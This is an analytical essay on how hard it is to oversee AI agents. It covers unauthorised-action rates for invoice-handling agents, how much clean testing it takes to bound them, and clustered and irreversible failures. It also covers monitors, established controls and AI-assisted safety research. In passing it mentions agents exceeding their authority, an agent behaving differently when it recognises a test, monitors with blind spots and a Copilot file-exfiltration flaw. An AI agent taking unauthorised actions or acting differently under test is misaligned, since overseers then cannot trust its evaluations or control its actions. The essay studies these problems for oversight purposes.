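If an agent behaves properly in 99.9% of its actions and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of taking at least one unauthorised action in a run of 1,000. For a 99% chance of a run with no unauthorised actions, their rate has to fall to about one in 100,000.

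Showing that the rate is this low takes even more work. If an agent's true failure rate were one in 1,000, it would have only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent actions without a failure. A company that sees 3,000 clean actions can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Halving the target rate doubles the number of clean actions required.

| Rate of unauthorised actions | Chance of none in 1,000 actions | Clean actions needed to show the rate is lower |
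|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | About 300,000 |

By comparison, a company can estimate the agent's average performance from 400 invoices. If the agent handles 380 of them correctly, its true success rate is probably within about two percentage points of 95%. If it processes 2,000 invoices a month and takes ten actions on each, the company would need 15 months to observe 300,000 actions. By then, the company might well have switched to a different model and have to start again. Testing in a simulation could be faster, but the results would be useful only if the simulation resembled real work and the agent didn't behave differently because it recognised the test.

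The same issue matters when reading METR's results, because a model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that take people 16 hours. If failures occurred at a constant rate throughout a task, which is a simplification, this model would reach 99.9% success only on tasks that take a person at most about 83 seconds. Most of these failures would be unfinished or incorrect work, not unauthorised actions. But a system can be very capable and still be unreliable by the standards of a payment department.

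OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to sell, is a practical example.

#### What the calculation leaves out

Failures may come in clusters. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions a day and makes no errors on 49 days out of 50, but takes 50 unauthorised actions on the remaining day because a supplier has changed its invoice format. The average is still one unauthorised action in 1,000, but the chance of a clean day is 98%, compared with 37% if failures were independent. Clusters make an off switch more useful, since stopping the agent after the first bad payment could prevent the other 49. They also make testing less reliable, because a month of clean results may mean only that nothing unusual happened.

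Some unauthorised actions also do little harm. In Anthropic's records of customers' agents, only 0.8% of tool calls seemed irreversible. If unauthorised actions were irreversible at the same rate, an agent that took one unauthorised action in every 1,000 would take an irreversible one about eight times in a million actions, and would have a better than 99% chance of completing 1,000 actions without one. The rate may be different for unauthorised actions, however, particularly if someone is trying to steal money. Overseers can still concentrate on preventing irreversible actions, which is more achievable than building a perfect agent.

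Finally, builders of some products also have to prevent rare failures. Nobody would buy a car whose brakes failed once in every 1,000 uses. Building and overseeing differ most clearly for general-purpose agents, which developers can sell for drafting and research long before anyone should trust them with a bank account. The difference mostly disappears for an agent sold to make payments, because reliable limits are part of what the customer is buying.

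How hard oversight is compared with building the system also depends on the standard that oversight must meet. European law requires people to oversee high-risk systems effectively, but this requirement doesn't specify a maximum failure rate. Arb Research averaged three outside ratings of safety at the five companies and got scores from 17% to 51%. These scores suggest that the companies fall well short of what the raters want, but they don't measure how often an agent will exceed its authority. A bank could set its own standard, such as no more than one irreversible unauthorised payment in ten million. It could then say how far it was from meeting that standard, which most companies cannot do today.

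### Reasons to think oversight is easier

#### Checking can be easier than doing

It takes much longer to write a good contract than to check that it contains the agreed price. Similarly, a monitor for an invoice agent can compare the account number with the supplier file without repeating the agent's work. This is one reason a weaker or cheaper model can sometimes supervise a stronger one.

The advantage is greatest when the reviewer knows what to look for. An auditor can confirm in a minute that a payment broke the rules, but may have to examine thousands of payments to find it. Proving that an agent did nothing wrong means checking everything it did. People can also overlook a fault that is easy to confirm once someone points it out, as programmers often did in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

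Even when checking work is easier than doing it, the amount of checking grows with the amount of work. If agents do the work of 20 people and checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, the company needs two reviewers. If the agents later do the work of 1,000 people, it needs 100. The company can automate more of the checking, but then it has to establish how often the automated reviewer is wrong. When reviewers can't understand the work, checking it may be no easier than doing it, which is the situation that worries Leike and Hubinger.

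#### Established controls already go far

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that established engineering and institutional controls can do much to keep AI systems under control. Bengio and colleagues' view that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents supports this claim, as do the details of those incidents. OpenAI gave many agents the same credential and let a test continue after an alert, and doing better in either case would have required no scientific discovery.

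This is a strong reply to the claim that today's oversight mainly lacks scientific knowledge, but a weaker one to the claim that practice is far from adequate. The companies employ some of the world's best engineers and still left out known controls. If they did so because controls are tedious to maintain and slow down the work, other companies will probably do the same. Clearer rules and stronger incentives might help more than new research, but getting hundreds of organisations to follow good practice every day is also a difficult problem.

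It is also easier to name the missing control after an incident than before it. Suppose an agent has 20 ways to cause serious harm, and the company has a 95% chance of blocking each one, independently of the others. The chance that it has blocked all 20 is 36%. If an incident follows, investigators will find one way that was left open and an existing method that would have blocked it. They will be right that the incident was preventable, even though the company had blocked nearly all the others.

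Srikumar and Nguyen support sandboxes and other limits on what agents can do, but point out that designers can only block failures they predict. Monitoring is for the failures designers did not predict, and it is harder than enforcing a list of permissions because someone has to recognise an unfamiliar problem. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, through which an outsider could obtain a user's sensitive files, as an example of a failure that was hard to foresee.

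The argument from established controls also applies better to some systems than to others. A payment limit works however clever the agent is, as long as the bank enforces it. But an agent that designs medicines or writes another AI system's code may need much more freedom to be useful, and nobody can list every acceptable action in advance.

#### AI can help with the research

Oversight researchers can use AI to write tests, search logs and propose better monitors. Anthropic suggested in an August 2026 study that AI can speed up safety research. There is also evidence that AI is already helping with AI research more broadly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers estimated a roughly fourfold gain in productivity with Claude Mythos Preview, though it says this is probably too high. The paper also cites Favaro and Clark's comparison of research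 decisions, in which the model did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

These gains also help the people building AI systems. Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop adequate oversight for each new model and eight months to develop the next model. If AI makes both kinds of work four times as fast, oversight takes three months and the next model takes two, so oversight is still late. AI closes the gap only if it speeds up oversight research more than building, or if the company uses the time it saves to delay the next release.

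Some of the work on oversight is also hard to speed up. An experiment on whether clerks stop reading approval prompts after three weeks takes at least three weeks. Banks and software firms have to negotiate a shared format for agents' permissions, and legislators work at their own pace. AI might help more with research on monitors, which researchers can test thousands of times a day, than with research on the people who have to act on an alarm.

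Someone also has to check the research that AI produces. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that progress on alignment is too slow given when its author expects superhuman AI, but the author is still uncomfortable with leaving an advanced system to align itself unsupervised. If an AI system designs a monitor with a blind spot, reviewers may accept it because it passes every test they thought of, and then depend on it to catch other systems' mistakes.
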